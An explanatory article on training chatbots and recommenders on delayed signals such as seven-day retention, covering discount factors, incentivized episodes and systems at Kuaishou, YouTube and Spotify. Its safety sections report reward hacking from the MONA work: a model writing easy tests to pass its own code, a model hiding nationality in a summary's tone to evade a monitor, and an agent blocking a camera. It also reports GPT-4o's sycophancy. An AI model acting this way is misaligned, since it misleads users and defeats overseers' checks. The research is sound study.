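# Training AI systems on delayed outcomes and user retention: how such signals lengthen the horizon they optimize over

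## What does it mean to train a system on what happens after an interaction ends?

Developers usually train AI systems on judgments of the output itself, such as whether an answer is right, whether a rater prefers it or whether the user clicks on it. Some developers also use delayed outcomes, which are events recorded later, such as whether the user comes back the next week, keeps the work the system produced or renews a subscription. They use these records to adjust the system or to decide which version to release. Companies that run recommender systems, which pick the next video, song or post, have used delayed outcomes for years, and makers of chatbots and coding assistants have adopted versions of the practice.

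Suppose a company scores its chatbot's replies by whether the user returns within seven days. On Monday a user asks for help with a cover letter, exchanges a dozen messages with the chatbot and closes the app. If the user opens the app again by the following Monday, every reply in the conversation gets a 1; otherwise every reply gets a 0. In the next round of training, the company adjusts the model to make replies like those that scored 1 more likely. The replies get the same 1 whether the user came back because the letter was good, because the chatbot signed off with an offer to rehearse the interview the next day, or because a friend mentioned the app.

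In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from scores called rewards. The policy is the rule that maps the system's inputs to its actions. For a chatbot, the policy is the model, which maps the conversation so far to a reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The company presents the model with a prompt, rates the responses, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity that designers treat as one unit, such as a game of chess or a single conversation with a chatbot.

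Where an episode has several steps, designers must also settle how much a later reward counts toward an earlier action. The discount factor, written γ, does this. The standard objective is to maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₖ is the reward k steps from now. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Training meant to reward a policy only for effects within the current step or interaction goes by the name of myopic training.

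A contextual bandit is a simpler kind of learner. It takes one action in a given situation and gets one reward, with no planning over later steps. An A/B test is an experiment in which a company randomly assigns live users to two or more versions of a product and compares what they do.

### How late the signals arrive

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes work on Meta's AI assistant, lists signals a developer might choose from: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. Only the return visit happens after the interaction has ended.

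Even within an interaction, some signals take a while to arrive. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a reply on the Chai companion app as engaging if the user then sent a set number of further messages. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's AI characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried a model that predicts whether the user will continue within ten minutes. Both measures capture a reply's effect on what the user does next, but only within the same conversation.

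Coding assistants are a borderline case. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, write that Cursor's coding model gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They also report how often an edit persists in the user's codebase, but not over what period they checked.

Return visits take longer, and papers define "retention" differently. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, use the word for the share of users who visit again, commonly on the next day. Irvine and colleagues define Day X retention as the share who use the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. Han and colleagues count users as retained if they are active at least once from day 8 to day 14. A user who returns on day two and never again counts as a success for the imaginary chatbot above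 but not under "D7 retention", which requires activity seven days after first use.

Some outcomes take even longer to observe. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a podcast recommender at Spotify whose reward is the user's engagement over the following 60 days. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with staff from 15 online platforms, mentions subscriptions that come up for renewal every 30 days.

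| Signal | Typical delay | Inside the interaction? | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click, thumbs-up, heart reaction | Seconds | Yes | Han and colleagues |
| User continues the conversation | Up to ten minutes | Yes | Nie and colleagues |
| Length of the session | Minutes | Yes | Irvine and colleagues |
| Edit persists in the codebase | About an hour or more | No | Jackson and colleagues |
| Time until the next visit | Hours to days | No | Cai and colleagues |
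| Next-day and D7 retention | One day, seven days | No | Cai and colleagues |
| Activity in days 8–14 | Up to two weeks | No | Han and colleagues |
| Later satisfaction survey, renewal, task success | Weeks | No | Sigerson and colleagues, for renewals |
| Engagement over 60 days | Two months | No | Zhang and colleagues |

Late signals are slow to collect. To measure Day 30 retention, a company must keep the same users on the same chatbot for 30 days. Chai therefore compared its candidate systems on conversation length, usually measured over twelve hours, and ran the month-long test only for candidates that beat the previous best, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. Late signals are also noisy. Cai and colleagues point out that social events affect return visits, that the figures differ between weekdays and weekends, and that very active users come back whatever the system shows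 them. It is also unclear which of the dozens of videos in a session led a user to return.

For these reasons, many companies train on a prediction of the late outcome. *GenRec* (2026), on a recommendation model at Netflix, calls the true long-term metrics "noisy and delayed" and replaces them with proxies learned from historical data. A short-run measurement used this way is a proxy metric, and a prediction computed from one or more proxy metrics is a surrogate index. Which proxies to use is an open question. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), from Pinterest, combines several because no single signal fully captures long-term value on the platform.

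### Reward, selection, evaluation

The seven-day return in the cover-letter case is a reward because it is used in the training updates. Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video platform where Cai and colleagues work, also uses return visits as a reward, and trains its policy to shorten the time between sessions.

A delayed outcome can instead decide which trained model users get. Meta's AI characters are an example. In the reinforcement learning that Nie and colleagues describe, the policy produces one reply to a fixed conversation history. The reward comes mainly from a model of human annotators' preferences and does not include return visits. But the team ran a seven-day A/B test for every new model and every promising change to the training recipe. They measured engagement breadth (the average share of the periods in that week in which a user engaged at all) and engagement depth (how much the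 users who did engage used the product). They replaced one reinforcement learning algorithm with another because the replacement gave better engagement in these tests. A week of user behaviour therefore helped shape the sequence of models through an outer loop, which is a selection process that sits on top of the training algorithm.

A company may instead only monitor retention, showing the number on a dashboard without automatically acting on it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) is compatible with this reading. The company writes that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, but does not say that it uses returns as a training reward.

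Evaluation becomes selection when people act on the results, as they usually do. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants agreed that estimated long-term effects are one of several inputs to launch decisions. According to a New York Times investigation summarized by the news site The Decoder, a candidate version of GPT-4o did well in A/B tests because users returned more often, and OpenAI's management approved it over the objections of the team responsible for the model's tone. The Decoder writes that OpenAI "optimized" the chatbot for interaction, which could refer to training or selection, but the episode it recounts is an example of selection.

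The same signal can do several of these jobs at once. Han and colleagues built a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart reaction. They used it as a training reward and an offline evaluator, and they recommend it as a gate for releases. Retention informed their choice of reward but was not itself the reward. They chose hearts partly because a rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation among users does not establish that a model that collects more hearts will retain more people.

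### Three horizons

The "horizon" of such a system can mean any of three quantities, which can differ from one another.

The measurement window is the time after an action during which events can still change the reward for it. For the imaginary chatbot, it is seven days. The credit span is the stretch of later rewards that the algorithm counts toward an action. It depends on γ and on where the designers end one episode and start the next. The third span is how far ahead the trained policy's predictions affect its choices.

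Spotify's podcast recommender learns from a reward that takes 60 days to complete, but the learner is a bandit. Each recommendation gets its own reward, and the algorithm does not work out how today's recommendation will change the same user's response to later ones. Zhang and colleagues treat delayed rewards and the effects of successive actions on the same person as separate lines of research.

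Kuaishou's system shows that the discount factor γ alone can be a misleading guide to how far ahead a system optimizes. A session there consists of several requests, each answered with six videos, and the reward arrives only when the user next opens the app, hours or days later. The algorithm applies γ only between sessions, so every request within a session gets full credit for the gap that follows. In a simulator built from a public dataset of the platform's logs, Cai and colleagues compared a stripped-down version of their method at two settings. At γ = 0, which counts only the next gap, users took 2.001 days on average to return. At γ = 0.9, which also counts later gaps, they took 1.961 days, and next-day retention rose from 59.6% to 60.1%. The improvement was modest, and the γ = 0 version was already learning from something that happened after the user had left. Setting γ to zero excludes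 the rewards of later steps but doesn't shorten the period that the remaining reward covers.

Neither of the other two horizons determines what goals the trained policy learns. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of maximizing coins over all time and still do well, since training doesn't measure what happens after the ten minutes. Conversely, a chatbot trained on seven-day user returns might learn only a habit of warm sign-offs, without predicting anything about the next week. Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the stretch of time whose consequences can causally affect the training updates, and he warns that it need not match the conversation or game that designers call an episode.

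### Why designers wanted short horizons and businesses want long ones

Safety researchers had a particular reason to like myopic training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender that a company judges by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better. It can also improve if its recommendations change the audience, for instance by driving away people whose tastes are hard to predict. The benefit of changing the audience comes only in later rounds, so a learner that is truly myopic has no incentive to do it. (They also found that setting γ to zero does not guarantee such a learner.)

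*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case for language models. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers graded on those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model came to write correct but very easy tests, which raised the later code's score. It did not do this when the researchers stopped the coding reward from counting toward the test-writing step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the general rule that a system should not be updated on outcomes beyond a limited time horizon. To keep some foresight, Farquhar and colleagues let an overseer reward steps that look useful in advance, but they insist that this approval must not depend on what the action later brought about. A return visit within seven days is one such consequence. They accept that their method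 may reduce performance, and they do not recommend it for today's systems.

Businesses, by contrast, worry about horizons that are too short, because they want users to still be there months later. Zhang and colleagues note that algorithms drift toward extremely short-term goals, such as clicks, when they learn only from what they observe before the next user arrives. Sigerson and colleagues describe the standard problem as using a seven-day A/B test to predict how a change will affect daily active users six months out, and they suggest that chatbot makers may face a similar one.

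Developers also have a non-commercial reason to use delayed signals, since a user who enjoys a flattering answer may later regret it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and it later named a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor. The fixes in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* included a plan to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in its feedback. Return visits don't measure satisfaction directly, because people also go back to a system out of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives, according to earlier findings cited in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024). A later survey may detect a user's regret, but a count of return visits records regretful and contented users who come back as the same success.

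## How can a delayed reward lengthen the horizon when each interaction is its own episode?

In the usual method for training a chatbot on human preferences, each episode consists of one prompt and one completion, the completion has no effect on which prompt comes next, and a single reward covers the entire completion (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Rewards from later conversations are not counted, so the discount factor γ between conversations is in effect 0. If a company keeps this setup but replaces the rater's score with a record of what the user did over the following week, it trains the chatbot for its effects on that week.

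### The update for a single reply

Let x be the conversation so far, a the reply, and π(a|x) the probability that the policy gives reply a. The company waits for a time W after the reply and records an outcome Y, such as 1 if the user has come back and 0 otherwise. Write m(x, a) for the average value of Y when the policy gives reply a to conversation x. Training tries to maximize J, the average outcome over all conversations:

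J = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) · m(x, a) ]

It does so by moving the model's weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Assume for now that the weights affect only π, the choice of reply. Since ∇π equals π · ∇log π, an identity that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the log-derivative trick, the gradient becomes an average over replies that the policy actually gave:

∇J = E[ Y · ∇log π(a|x) ]

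The term ∇log π(a|x) is the direction of change in the weights that increases the probability of reply a. For each recorded reply, training moves the weights in that reply's direction, in proportion to Y. Developers often subtract a baseline from Y, such as the average outcome for similar conversations. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) describes how this makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it.

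The formula is easier to read for a policy that picks from a fixed list of replies. Give each reply a score zₐ, and let the standard softmax function turn the scores into probabilities. Then

∂J/∂zₐ = π(a|x) · (m(x, a) − m̄(x))

where m̄(x) is the average outcome across the replies the policy might give. Training raises the score of a reply whose outcome beats that average and lowers the score of a reply that falls short.

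Neither γ nor W appears in the formula. The window matters only through m(x, a), which includes every way the reply can affect Y before time W runs out. If a friend mentions the app for reasons unrelated to the reply, this raises Y equally for every reply, so it cancels on average but adds noise. The derivation still holds if the reward takes 60 days to arrive, as it does in Spotify's podcast recommender, even though textbooks define a contextual bandit as having an "immediate" reward.

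Farquhar and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the overseer in their one-step method lets the whole sequence play out in the real world and bases approval on the final result, instead of judging each step in advance. They write that the method would then be equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Two replies to one request

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. Reply A is a finished letter. Reply B is a good draft with a proposal to settle the closing paragraph tomorrow. After A, the probability that the user is satisfied is 0.90, and the probability that they return within seven days is 0.40. After B, these probabilities are 0.80 and 0.55.

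Rewarding satisfaction alone trains the chatbot to give A, and rewarding return alone trains it to give B. Most companies would reward a mix of the two. With a weight w on return and 1 − w on satisfaction, the reward is 0.90 − 0.50w for A and 0.80 − 0.25w for B.

| Weight on return (w) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
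| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | B |

Once the weight w exceeds 0.4, the chatbot learns to give up ten points of satisfaction now for fifteen points of return later in the week, even though each episode is still one reply and γ is still 0.

The length of the window can also change which reply training favors. Suppose no user comes back within an hour of closing the app. If the company only counts returns within that hour, both replies score zero on return, and A wins at every weight below 1. So at w = 0.5, lengthening the window from one hour to seven days changes the reply the chatbot is trained to give from A to B.

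Without a constraint, training would amplify even a small advantage until the chatbot always gave the favoured reply. Developers usually limit this with what Lambert describes as a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from the starting model. They set its strength with a number β. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the chatbot best balances reward against penalty by giving B 27% of the time at w = 0, 50% at w = 0.4 and 82% at w = 1. In a real product, the shift would therefore probably look gradual, and a developer comparing two nearby values of w might not notice it.

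The example is deliberately one where satisfaction and return favor different replies. In many cases the more helpful reply will also bring more people back, so the weight won't change which reply scores higher.

### Windows, discounts and value functions

Besides lengthening W, a company can extend the horizon by linking a user's sessions into one long sequence and setting γ above zero, or by training a model to estimate rewards not yet observed.

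A seven-day window gives full credit for a user's return on day seven and none for a return on day eight. A discount instead reduces the weight gradually, multiplying it by γ at each step. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which *POMRL* (2022) and many other works call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. This is only a rule of thumb, since the first ten steps at γ = 0.9 hold about 65% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction of the weight. At γ = 0.9, it takes 29 steps to cover 95%.

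How far ahead a discount factor reaches also depends on how long each step lasts. A γ of 0.9 reaches about ten days ahead if each step is a day, but perhaps only a few minutes if each step is a short video. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) mention two earlier recommenders that used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 with one recommendation per step. They consider the resulting effective horizons, about two and ten recommendations, short. In their own model of Spotify listeners, a step is a day and γ is the chance that a user who is active today has not left for good by tomorrow. Averaging over the unknown day the user leaves produces the same sum as discounting, so the effective horizon is the expected number of days the user will stay.

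Farquhar and colleagues prefer a hard cut-off to a discount for safety, because it guarantees that rewards beyond it have no influence. They tested different cut-offs in a small grid world where an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then earn the reward twice. As the researchers lengthened the optimization horizon, the agent found this trick more often. It also tended to do better at the task, which is why developers are reluctant to keep horizons short.

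A value function is a learned estimate of all the reward still to come from a given situation. An algorithm that uses one can stop observing after a single step, because it scores that step as

r + γ · v(next situation)

where v is the estimate. The estimate itself comes from earlier scores of the same kind. Credit for a distant reward can therefore pass backwards through a chain of situations, even if no recorded sequence ever ran the whole length of the chain.

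In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop in runs of only 200 steps. Standard software treats the end of such a run as if no further reward were possible. When the researchers added the value estimate at the cut-off, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Hopping is a favourable case, since step 50,000 looks much like step 50. A user's fortieth week with a chatbot may be very different from the first, and an estimate trained on short records could be badly wrong about it. In another of their tests, the agent had three steps to reach a goal and no information about how many remained. Its value estimates included rewards from goals it couldn't reach in time, so it headed towards them. Methods that wait for the complete result, like the update derived above, don't have this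 particular fault.

Maystre and colleagues describe a Spotify system that chooses a podcast to fill a single position in the app. It ranks the candidates with a value function, which estimates the user's total future reward if the rest of the system carries on as before. They note that this looks like a single-period decision but provably does at least as well as the old policy over the long run if the estimate is accurate. In one A/B test, listening time attributable to recommendations rose by 81% over 60 days among the affected users.

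### When the user returns before the window closes

The derivation assumed that the weights affect only the choice of reply. Suppose that the user comes back on Tuesday and the same chatbot answers. If Y measures, say, total activity in the seven days after Monday's reply, it now depends partly on how well the chatbot does on Tuesday. A change to the weights alters both conversations. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) gives the correction for a reward that itself depends on the weights, which here adds a second term:

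∇J = E[ Y · ∇log π(a|x) ] + E[ ∇m(x, a) ]

Monday's one-step update omits the second term. But Tuesday's conversation normally enters the training data too, with its own seven-day window, so training can still improve the chatbot's behaviour on Tuesday. The two windows overlap for six days, and anything the user does in that time counts towards both replies.

Training can therefore reinforce a strategy that spans several conversations. Reply B may do well only because the chatbot skilfully returns the next day to what the reply left unfinished. Maystre and colleagues make the same point about podcasts, where a show's first recommendation may be valuable only if later recommendations bring it up again. The two halves of such a strategy can each earn credit even if no episode contains both. Farquhar and colleagues would call the strategy multi-step reward hacking if designers did not want the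 result and neither half could achieve it alone.

Their experiment with loan applications is the closest test of this mechanism. A language model first summarized an application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. A decision step then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. When the summarizing step was rewarded based on an AI rater's judgment of the summary, the model did not pass nationality on. The researchers then kept the one-step optimization but based the reward on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy's decisions came to depend on it.

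The frozen copy could not adapt in return, but a live chatbot can, which might make coordination easier. In a related analysis, ordinary reinforcement learning first produced a trick that needed little coordination between the steps, and later a better one that needed more. But the loan experiment had two steps in quick succession, and outside events added no noise to the reward. Return visits are much noisier, so the same effect would take far more data to learn.

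Overlapping windows also make the end of the horizon less sharp. Events on day eight come too late to change the reward for Monday's reply, but they can change the reward for Tuesday's and so affect what the chatbot learns to do on Tuesdays. That in turn affects which replies are rewarded on Mondays. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a similar coupling in multi-step versions of their method. They call its effects hard to predict, but think it is probably more benign than optimizing for the distant rewards directly.

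### Where the episode ends

Carlsmith's two concepts of an episode help describe these examples. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that designers have chosen to call an episode and reward at the end, such as the conversation in the cover-letter case. The incentivized episode is the period whose consequences can causally affect the updates, which Carlsmith describes as the period that training "actively punishes the model for not optimizing". If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, and it may be much shorter.

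If satisfaction is the imaginary chatbot's only reward, the two episodes roughly coincide. Giving any weight to seven-day return extends the incentivized episode of each reply to seven days, even when the weight is below 0.4 and training still favours A. The weight determines how strongly later events affect training, and W determines how late those events can be.

Carlsmith uses a small game to show why we might expect the period that training optimizes over to match the designers' episode by default. Each day an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. He believes that basic policy-gradient methods learn to take the point, even though agents that give end up on richer days. Krueger and colleagues found this with simple agents. But Carlsmith is unsure whether an unexpectedly rich day might reinforce the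 habit of giving that led to it.

Yesterday's gift has already arrived by the time today's agent acts. It adds the same 10 points whichever option the agent picks, so by the formula above it cancels out of the average update, just as the friend's mention of the app did. This requires today's choice to be drawn independently of yesterday's. If the designers instead measure each day's reward over two days, today's gift falls inside the window. Giving then earns 10 and taking earns 1, so the same algorithm with the same γ of 0 learns to give, even if the designers still call each day an episode.

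Carlsmith deliberately leaves an overseer's predictions of later consequences out of the concept.

### An objection to the incentivized episode

In a comment on Carlsmith's post, a reader argued that the concept is confused and that some of the conclusions Carlsmith draws from it do not follow. The reader said a definition can identify which events do the incentivizing but not what they incentivize, so "incentivizing episode" would be a better name. The reader imagines designers who have excellent tools for inspecting a model's internals and reward any sign that the model cares about what happens after some date t, with every update occurring before t. On Carlsmith's definition, this training would not "directly pressure" the model to care about consequences after t, even though the designers built it to do that.

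The reader claims more generally that training can favour a goal that reaches beyond the episode if models with such a goal tend to do better within the episode, even if training does not target that goal directly. Similarly, someone who keeps x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two they are adjusting. The reader therefore rejects Carlsmith's statement that the most salient reason not to expect such goals is that, by definition, the gradients do not directly push towards them.

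*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides experimental support for the role of correlation. It describes a toy policy trained with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, where the reward depended only on an action's quality and ignored a second trait. Across runs with the same reward function, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. If chatbots that care about a user's distant future also get more seven-day returns, training on those returns should make such chatbots more likely, however episodes are defined. The toy trait was visible in the actions, however, and a goal would have to show up in behaviour during the week for the same thing to happen.

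The imaginary chatbot also shows a problem that the objection doesn't remove. Reply B could have two versions that bring back equally many users within the week. After one version, users are still content a month later, but after the other, many have cancelled. Both earn 0.55 on return, and if they satisfy users equally at the time, training treats them alike on average. Nothing that happens on day 30 can correct this. The reader's example of x and x² obscures the problem because x² follows from x by arithmetic, and no comparable rule links a return in the first week to contentment in the fifth. If early returns stop correlating with later contentment, training on seven-day returns will keep rewarding the wrong version, and only a later measurement would reveal it.

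The reader is right about the inference, but the concept of the incentivized episode is still useful. It identifies which events can alter the training signal, and designers can often work these out from the reward's definition and how the algorithm assigns credit. They can't use it to determine how far ahead the resulting model's goals will extend. Carlsmith concedes much of this in the post. He accepts that a longer-term goal can sometimes earn more reward within the episode, and that in such cases it is more natural to say that training does push towards it.

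## How did recommender systems come to be trained on return visits?

Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggested videos to maximise views. *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) acknowledges that this rewarded videos for attracting clicks, whether or not people kept watching, and gives cleavage thumbnails as an example. In March 2012, YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, the time people spend viewing, and in October it announced the same change for search. YouTube's later post *On YouTube's recommendation system* says that views fell by 20% as soon as it began using watch time in recommendations.

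The switch was meant to fix clickbait, but it also extended the measurement window from a single click to the rest of the visit. YouTube wanted a suggestion to increase viewing on the next video and on "successive views thereafter". It told creators that making their videos shorter or longer wouldn't help by itself, because it was optimizing for each video's contribution to a longer session. YouTube took extra viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also noted that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, and that more viewing meant more revenue for its partners.

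However, people can regret an evening spent watching videos, and that evening adds to watch time like any other. The later post mentions its author's late nights of random viewing. Companies have since tried to correct for this by asking viewers what they thought or checking whether they come back.

### Return visits enter the objective

*Returning is Believing* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents a contextual bandit that models when users return as well as what they click. It chooses items based on the chance of a click now, the clicks expected on later visits, and the value of learning more about the user. The goal is to collect as many clicks as possible from a group of users over a fixed period, so a return is valuable only for the clicks it makes possible.

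They proved that if an algorithm ignores return behaviour, its regret, meaning the clicks it loses compared with the best possible choices, inevitably grows in proportion to time. They also proved that, with high probability, their own algorithm's regret grows more slowly. They supported these results with simulations and logs from Yahoo's front-page news.

Wu and colleagues lengthened the horizon with a learned estimate of later rewards, rather than with the other two methods, the window and the discount factor. Two years later, *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Xia and colleagues, 2019) defined long-term engagement as a user's desire to stay with a feed longer and to open it repeatedly.

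### Kuaishou's reward for a quick return

Cai and colleagues built a system at Kuaishou, called RLUR, that uses return visits as the reward. They argue that ordinary recommendation models can't do this because those models predict a user's response to one video or one list, not to a whole session.

At each request, RLUR uses eight existing models to predict how the user will respond to each candidate video, for example by watching it for a long time, liking it or following its creator. Its policy then picks eight weights between 0 and 4, one for each model, based on the user's age, gender, location and past behaviour, along with details of the request and the candidate videos. A video's score is the weighted sum of its predictions, and the user gets the six videos with the highest scores. The policy can affect which videos the user sees, and so whether they return, only by changing these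 weights.

Write T₁ for the gap between the last request of the first session and the first request of the second, T₂ for the next gap, and so on. Training tries to minimize

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

The horizon is infinite because no session counts as the last. In the live system, the discount factor γ is 0.95 between sessions, which worked better than the other values the team tried and gives an effective horizon of 20 sessions. Requests within a session are not discounted, because if they were, the gap before the next visit would have almost no weight for a user who made dozens of requests per visit.

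RLUR uses all three ways of lengthening a horizon. Its reward arrives after the session ends, the discount links one session to the next, and a value function called a critic estimates the total of all future gaps between sessions. The team also had to deal with the noise, bias and delay in return visits.

To reduce the noise, Cai and colleagues divide each gap by an estimated lower bound on its expected length. They find the length that 60% of gaps fall below, and train a classifier to estimate the probability that a given gap will be shorter than that. The lower bound is this length multiplied by the probability that the gap will be longer.

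Suppose the 60% mark is ten hours. Ana has an 80% chance of returning before then, so her bound is two hours. Ben has a 20% chance, so his is eight. If both come back after four hours, Ana's session scores 2 and Ben's scores 0.5. Lower is better, so in training the same four-hour gap counts as a poor result for Ana and a good one for Ben.

The researchers also cap this ratio at 3, so once Ana has been away for six hours, or Ben for 24, a longer absence doesn't change the score. The cap limits how long each gap is measured, even though the sum includes an unlimited number of gaps.

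To keep very active users from dominating the training, the team trains one policy for them and another for less active users.

Delayed rewards make training unstable, because a reward that arrives hours or days later results from the choices of an older policy. The researchers added a term to the training objective that is meant to give less weight to records on which the old and new policies differ a lot. They also added faster rewards for watch time, for interactions such as likes and comments, and for reaching situations the policy has rarely encountered. A second critic learns from these faster rewards, and the two critics have equal weight in training.

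Although the return score and the immediate reward have equal weights, watch time could affect the policy much more than return visits do unless Kuaishou rescales the figures. The return score for a session is at most 3, while the immediate reward counts watch time in seconds, which can easily reach 100 over six short videos.

### What RLUR achieved

In a simulator built from Kuaishou's public logs, users returned after an average of 1.892 days with the full RLUR system and 2.036 days with the baseline. Next-day retention was 61.8% with RLUR and 58.7% with the baseline. The baseline used the cross-entropy method, a black-box search that companies commonly use to tune ranking weights.

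Only part of this gain came from the longer horizon. Raising γ to 0.9 shortened the average return time by 0.040 days, compared with 0.069 days from the remedies for noise, bias and delay.

The live test compared RLUR with the same kind of baseline for more than 100 days. By the end, users in the RLUR group opened the app 0.45% more often. Daily active users were up 0.2%, next-day retention 0.053% and seven-day retention 0.063%. Cai and colleagues say that a change of 0.01% in retention is statistically significant on short-video platforms. The gains grew slowly until day 80 and then rose sharply until day 100, but the researchers don't explain the sharp rise. Kuaishou launched the system in full, although the test can't isolate the effect of rewarding return visits because the baseline used an entirely different learning method.

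### Rewards relative to a user's habits

Some of the same researchers had already tried another design in *ResAct* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2022), which rewarded each return by comparing the gap before it with the user's own average gap. The reward is the average gap divided by the actual one, rounded down and capped at 5. If a user usually returns after eight hours, the system receives a reward of 2 when they return after four hours and 0 when they return after nine. The researchers chose a relative measure because rewarding short gaps alone would favour people who already use the app heavily, and the company also wanted to turn occasional users into frequent ones.

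For users with long average gaps between visits, the formula caps the average at the 75th percentile across all users, which was 11.3 hours in the paper's data. If someone usually comes back every two days, their return produces a reward only if it happens within 11.3 hours. Although the paper is about long-term engagement, nothing that happens more than half a day after a session can change its return reward.

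Any longer horizon has to come from the discount factor and the critic. ResAct applies a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 at every request, which gives an effective horizon of ten requests. The average session in its data had about four requests, so the horizon is about two and a half sessions, compared with 20 for RLUR. For half of the users in the ResAct data, the average gap between sessions was between 4.3 and 11.3 hours. For these users, ResAct's effective horizon is roughly 11 to 28 hours, and RLUR's is about four to nine days.

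ResAct also stays close to the recommender already in use, because experiments on live users can spoil their experience. It generates 20 imitations of what the existing system would recommend, adjusts each one slightly, and uses the critic to pick the best.

The researchers tested ResAct only on recorded data from 99,899 users followed for months. They gave more weight to records in which the old system had recommended something close to ResAct's choice. By this estimate, ResAct earned an average return-time reward of 0.798, compared with 0.684 for the best alternative. But these users had been using the old recommender, so the result can't show how their habits would change after months with ResAct.

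### Dropping the discount

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, remove the discount altogether. A generative flow network learns to produce each possible sequence with a probability proportional to its reward, where an ordinary reinforcement learner would concentrate on the best sequence it has found. The researchers hoped this would keep the recommender exploring a variety of good options. They treat each session as one sequence, with the reward

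R = ρ · exp(α(r₁ + r₂ + …))

Here ρ is the reward for how soon the user returned, r₁, r₂ and so on are the immediate feedback at each step, and α sets how much that feedback counts. In the live system, ρ is one divided by the time until the next visit. The network assigns a quantity called a flow to each point in the session. Training balances the flows at neighbouring steps, which passes the return reward back from the end of the session to each recommendation.

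Without a discount, feedback at the end of a session counts as much as feedback at the start. But the sequence stops at the next return, so later gaps between visits don't enter the reward. The method lengthens the measurement window but does not link sessions, much like RLUR with γ set to 0 between them. Its undiscounted reward therefore has a shorter horizon than RLUR's discounted one.

It still did better than RLUR in a simulator based on the same public logs, with an average return time of 1.496 days compared with 1.786. When the researchers removed the immediate feedback and trained on returns alone, clicks fell by 45% and users took 4.7% longer to come back. The return signal alone apparently gave too little information to learn from, even when the goal was to bring users back.

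In live tests on a large video platform, the method raised next-day retention by 0.015% at one stage of the ranking process. At another stage the change was 0.002%, which was not statistically significant. Retention rose more among less active users, by 0.069% and 0.056%. Watch time rose much more than retention did, by 0.558% and 0.224%.

### Asking users what they thought

YouTube responded to regretted viewing with a survey that asks some users to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most people don't respond, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given, and YouTube holds back some real answers to check the predictions. According to Arab News, the goal was to prevent the bad feelings that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. Mozilla has objected that, despite such claims, the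 evidence suggests YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers built this kind of signal into reinforcement learning on a large, unnamed platform. They looked at more than two million survey answers and found that people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently. Only about 2% of users answer a survey when they see one, and only one engagement record in thousands comes with an answer.

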